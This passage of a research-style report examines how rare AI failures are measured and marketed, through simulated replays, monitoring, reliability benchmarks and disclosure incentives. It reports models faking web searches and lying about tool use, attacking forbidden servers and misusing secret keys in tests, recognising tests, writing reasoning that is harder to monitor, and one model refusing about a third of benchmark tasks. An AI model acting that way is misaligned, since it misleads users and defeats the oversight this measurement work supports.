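For coding agents, another model imitated the tools' responses. At first, a model shown a real run and a simulated one mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, when the imitating model could also consult the original conversation, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

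The same judge produced both the forecasts and the measured rates, so these comparisons can't reveal mistakes that it makes consistently.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later simulated that model's release, their automated search found it, so the method could have revealed it in advance. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT during the period, and it was fairly common, so this result gives little evidence of how well the search finds rarer problems.

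Calculator hacking was about three times as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2, but the forecast for GPT-5.4 was about 21 times too low. A developer relying on it would have thought the problem had almost disappeared.

### The lowest rate it can measure

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure slightly rarer than this would still happen about 5,000 times a day.

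Finding a new kind of failure takes more examples. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new misbehaviour and found none. They assumed they would notice anything that appeared at least ten times, and set their detection threshold at 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000 conversations. A failure at that rate would appear 20 times on average and have a 99.5% chance of appearing at least ten times. By the same rule, a search of 200,000 replayed conversations would reliably detect only failures that occur in at least about one in 10,000 conversations.

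Williams and colleagues suggest using steered sampling to measure lower failure rates. They warn that even this wouldn't be enough if a new model's abilities led to failures that old conversations don't trigger.

### Can the model tell that it is a simulation?

GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of runs from every group of traditional tests. It often identified the traditional tests by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

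However, in this comparison GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations. In a test before release, an older model has written the earlier answers, and the new model might notice that. Li and colleagues found that how much a conversation looked like a test depended partly on which model had originally written it, even after another model had rewritten as many as the last nine messages.

OpenAI later used the method on 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. In 9.6% of simulated runs, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. The rate was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original runs, which came from several models.

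Astra improved on Sol more in a targeted test than in simulated use. In a hacking test designed to tempt models into attacking a forbidden server, Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. In the Codex simulation, the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as using a secret access key without permission, 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. This is a 53% reduction, with a range of about 30% to 70% after allowing for chance. The monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

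### Can outsiders run the same test?

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat, a public collection of chats, could take their place. Its chats date from 2023 and 2024 and come from people who used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free and agreed to share them. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write a new final answer in 100,000 of these chats. The WildChat-based forecasts of how often the models would misbehave were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. When comparing two models, the WildChat-based forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases.

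In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) added two older models to the analysis. WildChat reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use, but errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours that matter most when models work as agents, such as lying about tools. The 37-fold figure must have been calculated differently from the 2.44 average, because errors that large in six of the 19 behaviours would raise an ordinary average above 12. Even so, the method is weakest for these six behaviours. About two thirds of the sampled chats had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

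Outside testers usually can't see a model's reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the judge, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, but the difference could be due to chance.

Outsiders can therefore use WildChat to estimate roughly how often common failures occur in ordinary chat. Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 of its prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether the methods agree because WildChat reveals a tendency towards serious misbehaviour or because Petri's scores mostly reflect ordinary failures.

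Forecasts that are off by an average factor of 2.44 are too imprecise for an outsider to verify a developer's claim that a failure rate had fallen by a third. Only the developer has the private data needed to check the forecasts' accuracy for its own models. OpenAI has published such a check for its models, but forecasts based on WildChat may be less accurate for other companies' models because WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations.

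### Monitoring after release

After release, a developer can count failures on the inputs people really send. Monitoring can cover far more conversations than a test, so it can catch rarer failures if there aren't too many false alarms. OpenAI now monitors all use of Astra that involves tools. Monitoring may catch a failure too late to help the first people affected, but it can prevent later failures.

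User reports miss failures that people don't notice. Someone who asks for a safe dose of a medicine may not know the answer is wrong, and someone who gets a correct sum has little reason to check whether the model really searched the web. OpenAI tests new models on conversations in which users reported factual errors, but those conversations can't show how often errors occur in ordinary use.

Automatic monitors miss failures too. AISI has repeatedly improved a monitor that looks for models cheating in its tests, but still treats the number of cases detected as a lower bound.

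Developers can estimate how many failures a monitor misses by checking it against failures found another way. Suppose users report 50 real failures and the monitor had flagged 30 of them. It appears to catch 60% of failures, so if it correctly flagged 600 in total, the true number would be about 1,000. This assumes unreported failures are as easy for the monitor to detect as reported ones. If some are too subtle for both users and the monitor, the true number is higher.

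Monitoring may also become less reliable as models change. Many monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make this possible are weakening. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. The monitor in the Codex simulation relied on this reasoning, so part of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could be due to failures it missed.

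## Have rare failures fallen as fast as benchmark scores have risen?

When a model's score rises from 90% to 99%, its overall failure rate falls tenfold, but the score doesn't show whether failures on rare inputs also fell tenfold. If those failures stayed at 0.04% of all use, they would grow from 0.4% to 4% of the model's failures, and the score would be almost the same as if they had fallen tenfold. Rare failures have kept pace with benchmark scores only if their rate has fallen by about the same factor as the overall failure rate.

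Most of the available evidence is about something easier to measure, which is whether models get the same task right every time.

### Simple questions, sixteen attempts

Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, released Humanity's First Exam on 24 November 2026. It has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three variations that change details such as names, order or layout but require the same skill. Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times on 18 models and estimated the chance that 16 attempts at a family, four at each question, would all succeed.

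A single mistake sharply lowers a model's score on this measure. Suppose a model gets three of the four questions in a family right on all six runs and the fourth right on five. It has answered 23 of 24 correctly, or 96%, but its score for the family is 33% by the pass^k estimate described earlier.

The table shows results at the highest reasoning setting tested. The last column shows what the 16-attempt score would be if errors were independent and equally likely on every question.

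| Model | Right on a single attempt | Right on all 16 attempts | Expected with independent, evenly spread errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on groups of 16. The gap widens mostly because failures compound over repeated attempts. Opus fails four times as often as Astra on single attempts (8.8% against 2.2%) and about five times as often on groups of 16 (37.0% against 7.6%), so the longer test mostly makes the same difference easier to see. Refusals also account for some of the widening. If Kelly and colleagues had counted refusals and other runs without an answer as correct, Opus would have scored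 67.4% on groups of 16 instead of 63.0%.

Kelly and colleagues also report that every model could solve at least 98.5% of the families, and conclude that lack of ability rarely causes failures on these tasks. However, they count a family as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, even if the model always fails one of the family's four questions. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.9% of individual questions correctly at least once in four attempts, and 97.5% correctly all four times. Nearly all its failures are therefore steady, meaning they occur on questions it fails every time, whereas steady and intermittent failures contribute about equally across all 18 models. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is much less consistent, with 83.6% and 52.6%.

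The steady failures often affect only one question in a family. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had just one failed question, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. Models from different companies also tend to fail on the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, and 78 of the 108 runs on it failed. The other three questions had 11 failed runs in total.

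### Images and reasoning

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. GPT-6.2 Astra's 16-attempt score was 98.3% on maths and symbol problems but 90.2% on vision problems. People, by contrast, were most accurate on vision and least accurate on maths and symbols, though their results are for the original questions, including ones that Kelly and colleagues later discarded.

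Longer reasoning before answering helped Gemini 4 Carbon much more with symbols than with images. When Kelly and colleagues raised the model's reasoning setting from low to high, its 16-attempt score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and symbol problems, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision problems. A model can catch a slip in a calculation by checking its steps, but checking is less useful if it misread the picture at the start.

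A model's reliability therefore depends partly on how its user runs it. At the low setting, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 74.3%, below the older GPT-6 Astra's 80.9%, although the difference could be due to chance. The newer model also used fewer reasoning tokens at this setting, an average of 14 compared with 65.

### Are these failures surprising?

The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the exam is a poor sample of everyday use. GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.2% failure rate on these questions doesn't mean that it gets 2.2% of simple requests wrong. Nobody has measured how often people ask such questions in everyday use.

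People also made mistakes. Four people attempted each of the 136 original questions without tools, and 90.8% of their answers were correct. If their errors were independent and evenly spread, they would get all 16 attempts right only 21% of the time, but they weren't asked to repeat questions or try the variations. The selection of questions favoured people, because the researchers chose questions that models failed and dropped any original question that fewer than three of the four people got right. GPT-6.2 Astra was still more accurate than the average person on a single attempt. The exam shows that models make mistakes that surprise people, but not that the best models make more mistakes than people.

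The failures are also far more common than one in a million. By the rule of three, a model with no failures on 544 independent questions could still have a failure rate of up to about 0.55%. Another model reviewed the answers the judge marked wrong and flagged about 3% of them as possibly right, which is about 0.3% of all runs. If those flags are correct, the judge's false alarms alone would hide a true failure rate of 0.1%.

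### Newer models on the same questions

The exam results include several pairs of older and newer models, so they give some evidence about trends. The table compares the failure rate on single attempts with the chance of at least one failure in 16 attempts.

| Models compared | Failures on one attempt | Reduction | At least one failure in 16 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 | 14.3% → 6.6% | 54% | 50.3% → 26.3% | 48% |
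| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | 3.2% → 2.2% | 31% | 16.6% → 7.6% | 54% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol | 3.9% → 2.7% | 31% | 20.9% → 13.1% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.8 Flash | 16.2% → 12.9% | 20% | 55.3% → 43.2% | 22% |

In these four pairs, consistency improved about as fast as accuracy, and for Astra it may have improved faster. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved almost the same share of questions at least once in four attempts (98.0% and 97.9%), but the share solved in all four attempts rose from 94.9% to 97.5%. These comparisons are rough because each single-attempt score for the OpenAI models has a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

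The way the researchers chose the questions probably makes progress look faster than it is. They looked for questions that models available in mid-2026 got wrong, and 16 of the 18 models they tested came out after they finished collecting questions. The exam can therefore show old failures disappearing, but it mostly leaves out questions that earlier models got right and newer ones get wrong.

### The Princeton study

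Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University reached a less favourable conclusion about models released over roughly the two years to mid-2026. Their study, first published in February 2026 and later revised to include newer models, divides reliability into four dimensions and measures them with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
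| Robustness | How much accuracy an agent keeps when its tools fail, when data formats change, and when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails, and a Brier score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent avoids breaking a rule, and how mild its violations are |

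The Brier score here is 1 minus the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, with a success counting as 1 and a failure as 0. An agent that says it is 90% confident and then fails gets 0.19 for that task.

The study covers 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers gave each model 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that often requires web browsing, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, the 2024 customer-service test that introduced pass^k. They ran every task five times, then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, altered data formats, and tool failures triggered with a probability of 20%.

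The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. These errors affected the reliability results as well as accuracy, because an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

Accuracy rose substantially across the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents became better at matching their confidence to their success rate and broke fewer rules, but their results still varied between runs of the same task. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can solve a task in more ways.

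### How much depends on the metrics?

Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics to be independent of accuracy, so that a weak agent could still count as reliable. This affects the comparison between the two trends.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the scores of all 15 agents. The table compares the agents with the lowest and highest overall reliability.

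| | Lowest reliability | Highest reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 74.6% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Tasks without a rule violation | 67% | 98% |

Robustness had little room to improve because it was already close to its maximum of 1. It compares an agent's accuracy under difficult conditions with its own normal accuracy, so an agent that rarely succeeds can still score well. The least reliable agent scored 0.69 for overall reliability, which left room for a gain of only 0.31. The most reliable agent closed 58% of that gap, while the corresponding figure for accuracy was 70%. By this measure, reliability still lags behind accuracy, but by much less than it appears to in a plot of the raw scores.

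Outcome consistency can fall even when an agent improves. An agent that always fails a task scores 1 because its outcome never varies, while a version that succeeds on nine attempts in ten scores 0.64. In Princeton's results, the agent with 16.7% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, and an agent with 50.3% accuracy has 0.55.

The consistency average also includes costs and the order of actions. Unpredictable costs can be a problem for a company, and a varying order of actions makes an agent harder to audit. But neither means that a user got a bad result, so an agent can have a low consistency score without a high failure rate.

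Even so, the metric shows that good agents still get different outcomes when they repeat a task. The most reliable agent has an outcome consistency of 0.83, which implies that two runs of the same task end differently about 11% of the time. A user can't tell from one success whether the next attempt will work.

Rule violations fell faster than task failures, contrary to the overall finding. Between the two agents in the table, the share of tasks with a rule violation falls from 33% to 2%, about sixteenfold, while the share of failed tasks falls from 83% to 25%, a little more than threefold. The overall score excludes safety, so it does not reflect one of the largest improvements. However, a language model judged the violations, and a 2% violation rate is still far from rare.

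The revision also corrected the consistency formula, which had given a score of 0 to every task on which the five runs didn't all agree, so four successes out of five counted the same as two. Four out of five now scores 0.36. The researchers also blocked three ways agents could find the GAIA answers, including a file that contained them and copies of the test online. According to Princeton University, the general trend remained after these changes, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

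### Everyday tasks

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested repeatability on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting emails and listings. Its 84,600 attempts covered 19 models and five harnesses, the software through which a model reads files and uses tools.

| | One attempt | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 42.9% | 59.9% | 26.5% |
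| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |

If GPT-6 Astra's failures were independent and equally likely on every task, it would succeed on all three attempts only 24% of the time. About two thirds of its failed attempts were on tasks where it failed all three times, so retrying twice would not fix most of its failures.

Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 58.8%, below GPT-6 Astra's 62.5%, although it led at the highest reasoning setting, 66.4% to 64.3%. GPT-6.2 Sol trailed GPT-6.1 Sol even at the highest setting, although it scored higher on Humanity's First Exam. Results on simple questions therefore don't reliably predict results on longer tasks.

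ShellBench's grading is strict. In the restaurant task, agents chose the right venue in 828 of 846 attempts but passed in only 220, mostly because they hadn't named the required files. Koc and colleagues also report that 11.2% of attempts that met every correctness requirement failed a safety requirement. The true figure could be much lower, because people who checked a sample of the judge's decisions agreed with only 10 of the 17 safety failures it had flagged. Outsiders can't reconstruct every run from the available records. ShellBench is useful evidence that agents don't reliably repeat their successes, but most of the failures it counts are neither rare nor serious.

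### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a software task by how long a human expert takes to complete it. It then estimates the task length at which a model would succeed half the time, and the length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. If both lengths grow at the same rate, reliability at the 80% level is improving as fast as capability.

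METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists a 50% length of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives its 80% length as 25 minutes, so the 50% length was about 5.5 times as long. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's first estimates in February 2026 were 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes, a ratio of about 14. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% length grew more than sixfold, while the 80% length grew two and a half times.

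This looks like reliability falling behind, but the 50% estimate is very uncertain. After METR corrected an error in its method in March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the 50% length for Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. With an 80% length of about an hour, the ratio between the two could be from about 5 to more than 60. The comments on *METR Time Horizons* also raise measurement noise as a possible explanation, because the two lengths had previously moved together.

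The 80% length has since grown quickly. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* reports 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos in May 2026, about three times the figure for Opus 4.6. When METR added Mythos to its results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If the 50% length for Mythos was around 16 hours, it was about 5 times the 80% length, close to the ratio for GPT-5. These figures don't show a lasting rise in that ratio.

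The task-length scale can also distort the ratio. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with length. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% length was within the 2-to-30-minute range, where a small change in ability can change that length a lot.

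ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human task times could move a model's time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time of these horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the overall trend is more trustworthy than any single model's figures.

Success on 80% of tasks is also a long way from rare failure. METR fits a curve in which the odds of success depend on task length:

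success rate / failure rate = (T/t)^β,

where t is the task length, T is the length for 50% success, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, the two published lengths give a β of about 0.8. Extending the curve gives a length of about half a minute for 99% success and less than two seconds for 99.9%. These figures mean very little because METR's tasks can't test them. METR doesn't report a 99% length, partly because it would need many more very short tasks and because a few broken ones could change the result. It expects higher success levels to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar, but it hasn't measured this.

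In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities METR tests are also getting harder to measure.

### Does reliability follow from capability?

One could argue that reliability needs no separate work, because most kinds of unreliability have to disappear as models approach a 100% success rate. A model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it would be right to be fully confident every time.

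Princeton's results partly support this view. The 15 agents rank in nearly the same order by accuracy as by overall reliability (the rank correlation is about 0.88, where 1 would mean identical orders). Newer models in Humanity's First Exam improved on both measures. In METR's results, the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time has grown along with the length they complete 50% of the time.

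Rabanser and colleagues reply that the argument holds only at perfect accuracy. Current models are far from it on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve. Below perfect accuracy, two equally accurate models can fail in very different ways. Among the Princeton agents, one with 49.9% accuracy had an outcome consistency of 0.67, while one with 50.3% had 0.55. Two runs of the same task would end differently about 21% of the time for the more consistent agent and 28% of the time for the other. A company can work around failures that always happen on the same tasks, but not failures it can't predict.

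The point about harder tests is weaker for someone whose tasks stay the same, such as an airline that wants to automate refunds. If general progress cuts the failure rate on refunds from 5% to 0.01%, the airline may not need any separate work on reliability. But people also give better models longer and more important tasks, and then the failure rate they experience may not fall at all.

Progress has also been uneven in ways that general capability doesn't easily explain. Agents have become much better at judging their average chance of success, but not consistently better at telling which tasks they will fail. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers have trained models specifically for the things that improved, but can't check because the training methods are secret. Results on Humanity's First Exam were also uneven, since more reasoning almost eliminated mistakes on symbol problems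 but hardly helped on vision problems.

The evidence so far is consistent with better models usually failing less often, but some kinds of failure needing their own solution. The strong correlation between capability and reliability across Princeton's agents doesn't prove that greater capability made them more reliable, because developers may have worked on both at the same time.

### Failures below 0.1%

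None of these tests can track failures that occur less than once in 1,000 uses. A tester needs about 47,000 independent queries per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05% at 95% confidence. Humanity's First Exam has 3,264 runs per model, but they cover only 544 questions. ShellBench has 4,500 attempts for most models, on only 100 tasks. A METR evaluation takes about 1,000 runs.

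Most studies that measure lower failure rates do so at a single point in time. The five-nines study of school maths problems, for example, compared different models but didn't follow successive versions.

Apollo Research's test of falsified data is one of the few comparisons of successive models near this level. The failure rate fell about 200-fold from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, a much bigger change than any in the benchmarks above. But the test covered only one task, and Astra may have recognised that it was being tested.

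OpenAI's data on real ChatGPT conversations come closest to measuring a trend in actual use, and they show no general decline in failures. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, lying about tools and fabricating facts became more common, while help with violent wrongdoing became rarer. The data cover only a few months and one company's models, and the rates varied a lot from week to week.

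## Why are rare failures harder to observe and to market than benchmark scores?

Researchers with thousands of runs per model struggle to track failure rates below 0.1%. A company choosing between two models usually has far fewer runs, so it relies on a short trial and on what developers and outside testers publish.

### What a buyer can see

Suppose a developer raises a model's accuracy from 90% to 92%. On a 1,000-item test, the new version gets about 20 more answers right. If each version gets its own random set of items, the new version scores higher about 94% of the time.

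If the developer instead leaves accuracy alone and cuts the rate of a serious failure from 0.1% to 0.01%, the expected number of failures on a 1,000-question test falls from 1 to 0.1. The old version has a 37% chance of showing no failures, and the new version has only about a 60% chance of showing fewer than the old one. When it does, the difference is usually one failure against none, which a single mistake in the answer key could also produce. Yet a customer who sends 10 million requests a year would get 1,000 failures instead of 10,000.

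A customer's own trial has the same limit. If five employees each send ten requests a day for two working weeks, they send 500 in total. The old version has a 61% chance of completing the trial without the failure, and the new version has a 95% chance. If the failure did occur, the employees would also have to notice it.

Expert testers can be short of time too. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before Anthropic released it. METR used five tasks to help judge how much the model would speed up AI research, and didn't try to assess whether the model behaves as intended.

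Capabilities are much easier to demonstrate than low failure rates, because one success can be enough. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with a list of feats, including a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours. A computer can check a formal proof, so one successful run shows that the model can produce one, but showing that a model rarely fails takes more than one run.

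### The market argument

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained why sellers earn little extra for quality that buyers can't verify. Suppose half of all used cars are worth $10,000 to buyers and half $5,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers will pay at most the average, $7,500. If owners of good cars want at least $8,000, they withdraw them. Buyers then realise that only bad cars are left, and the price falls to $5,000.

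An AI customer might send a million requests a year and lose $100 on each failure. Cutting the failure rate from 0.01% to 0.001% would prevent 90 failures and save the customer $9,000. If the improvement cost the developer $4,000 per customer and the customer could verify it, both would gain from any price between $4,000 and $9,000. If the customer couldn't verify it and gave the developer's claim a one-in-five chance of being true, they would pay at most $1,800, and the developer would lose money by making the improvement. A customer who realizes this would expect the developer not to make it, and so would have no reason to pay extra.

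How well this describes the AI market depends on four premises:

1. Buyers can't measure low failure rates themselves.
2. Developers don't share an input distribution or a failure criterion, so buyers can't compare published rates.
3. The best data for estimating the rates are private.
4. A developer that publishes a failure rate can look worse than one that publishes none.

Some large customers can measure low failure rates, though small ones can't. A company that uses a model to process 10 million invoices a month would get about 1,000 failures at a rate of 0.01%, and would find many of them when its accounts didn't balance. It could then switch to another developer. Akerlof noted that guarantees and brand names can also reassure buyers who can't inspect a product.

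Testers don't share definitions of failures such as hallucination. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the previous version, reports a rate of 4.2% for that model on an "internal hallucination benchmark". These rates aren't comparable. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer to a factual question, while OpenAI appears to measure how often a model makes misleading claims about its own abilities.

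Testers also differ in how they treat refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, found that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. They compared it with other models both on the tasks it completed alone and on those where the older model helped. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 on the same exam and noted that Fable's results left out nine tasks that had used a fallback model. A customer who needed those tasks done might count every refusal as a failure.

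AI developers and outside testers both hold data they keep private, which makes testing harder. Only OpenAI can replay recent ChatGPT conversations to forecast how a new model will behave. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data retention rules would have exposed its private questions.

A developer that publishes its rate of serious failures can look worse than a less reliable rival that publishes nothing. Suppose one developer reports 20 serious failures in 100,000 real conversations, while a rival has 200 in the same number but doesn't report them. Journalists can quote only the 20. If buyers treated silence as a bad sign, the developer with the lowest rate would gain by publishing it. The next best would then have to publish too, and so on until only the worst stayed silent. But this works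 only if buyers can compare and check the rates, which is hard when developers don't share definitions of failure and keep their data private.

### What developers announce

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra has 40 rows of results, 34 on capabilities and 6 on alignment (whether the model behaves as intended).

| | Capability rows | Alignment rows |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 34 | 6 |
| With a figure for another company's model | 26 | 1 |
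| Labelled as OpenAI's internal tests | 4 | 4 |
| With the number of trials | 0 | 0 |

Five of the six alignment rows are failure rates, so OpenAI does advertise failure rates. It calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" in its first sentence, then reports that Astra went beyond its authorised target in none of its runs on a hacking test, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48%. A difference that large would be obvious in 100 runs. OpenAI doesn't present any of the five as a failure rate in ordinary use, and it chose the tasks in its computer-use test because they tend to provoke misbehaviour.

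Readers can't tell how reliable a very low failure rate is without knowing the number of trials. On a test of whether models try to bypass a safety check, Sol's rate is 0.29% and Astra's is 0.00%. Sol's figure could be 1 failure in 345 runs or 29 in 10,000. If Astra had the same number of runs as Sol, the rule of three puts its true rate below 0.87% for 345 runs and below 0.03% for 10,000.

OpenAI also reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in a software-analysis test on a single attempt and 99.2% within four attempts (pass@4). The pass@4 score doesn't show what share of tasks Astra solved on all four attempts (pass^4), which must have been between about 61% and 74% if the attempts were independent. According to a note, the scores are "the maximum at any effort", so a customer using one reasoning setting may not get all of them.

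Anthropic's announcements similarly pair exact capability scores with looser statements about failures. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports a score of 70.6% on a coding test, up from 10.3% for Sonnet 5, but its introduction says only that the new model "improves on or matches" the old one on most measures of alignment. The introduction to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that model is "much less likely" than recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse, but doesn't give a rate.

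The Opus introduction does include one count from repeated attempts, in which the model made a web app's pages load faster 39 times out of 40. This result is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 13%. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's main alignment test is larger, with roughly 2,000 scenarios. If a failure never occurred in 2,000 independent scenarios, its rate in scenarios of that kind would be below 0.15%.

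Developers do publish unflattering results, though mostly in longer documents. Anthropic's detailed safety report for Opus 5.5, the *System Card* (2026), says that the model refused a smaller share of malicious requests in agent tests than any other model Anthropic evaluated. OpenAI's announcement shows Astra behind Claude Fable 5.1 on some capability tests and states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's.

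Outside coverage can also give hallucination rates less prominence than other results. Artificial Analysis lists five main findings about GPT-6.2, including a lack of progress in coding, but mentions the model's 59% hallucination rate only in a chart caption. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) leads with the model's rank, although it mentions in its summary that the model hallucinated more than its predecessor on a factual test.

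These examples fit the market argument but don't prove it. Developers may emphasize capabilities because customers care more about them, and none of the announcements shows how much a customer would pay for a verified reduction in failures.

### Choosing which scores to publish

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that developers select favourable results. It analysed about 2 million comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people submit a question, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The comparisons covered 243 models from 42 providers.

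"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta had as many as 27 private versions on the site in a single month before it released Llama 4. Private testing has legitimate uses, such as keeping an unreleased model anonymous, but publishing only the best score biases the results. If a company tests ten equally good versions and each score has a typical random error of 10 points, the best of the ten will look about 15 points better than it is, on average.

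Large companies also received more of the data. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared about 30%. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a similar test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Singh and colleagues conclude that companies can tune models to the Arena without making them better in general. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained that its own model appeared too rarely.

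The study is about votes, but the same selection could easily hide a failure rate. If a company tests ten versions on 1,000 items each, and every version has a true failure rate of 0.1%, there is a 99% chance that at least one version shows no failures. The chance is still about 40% at a true rate of 0.3%, which a test of 1,000 items with no failures is supposed to rule out with 95% confidence.

Votes also give a company little reward for removing rare failures. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that leaderboards like the Arena measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions. If a model fails on an extra 0.1% of questions and loses all of those votes, its share of wins falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. For a model that wins about half its votes, this lowers its rating by less than one point on the usual scale.

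### Failures that spread online

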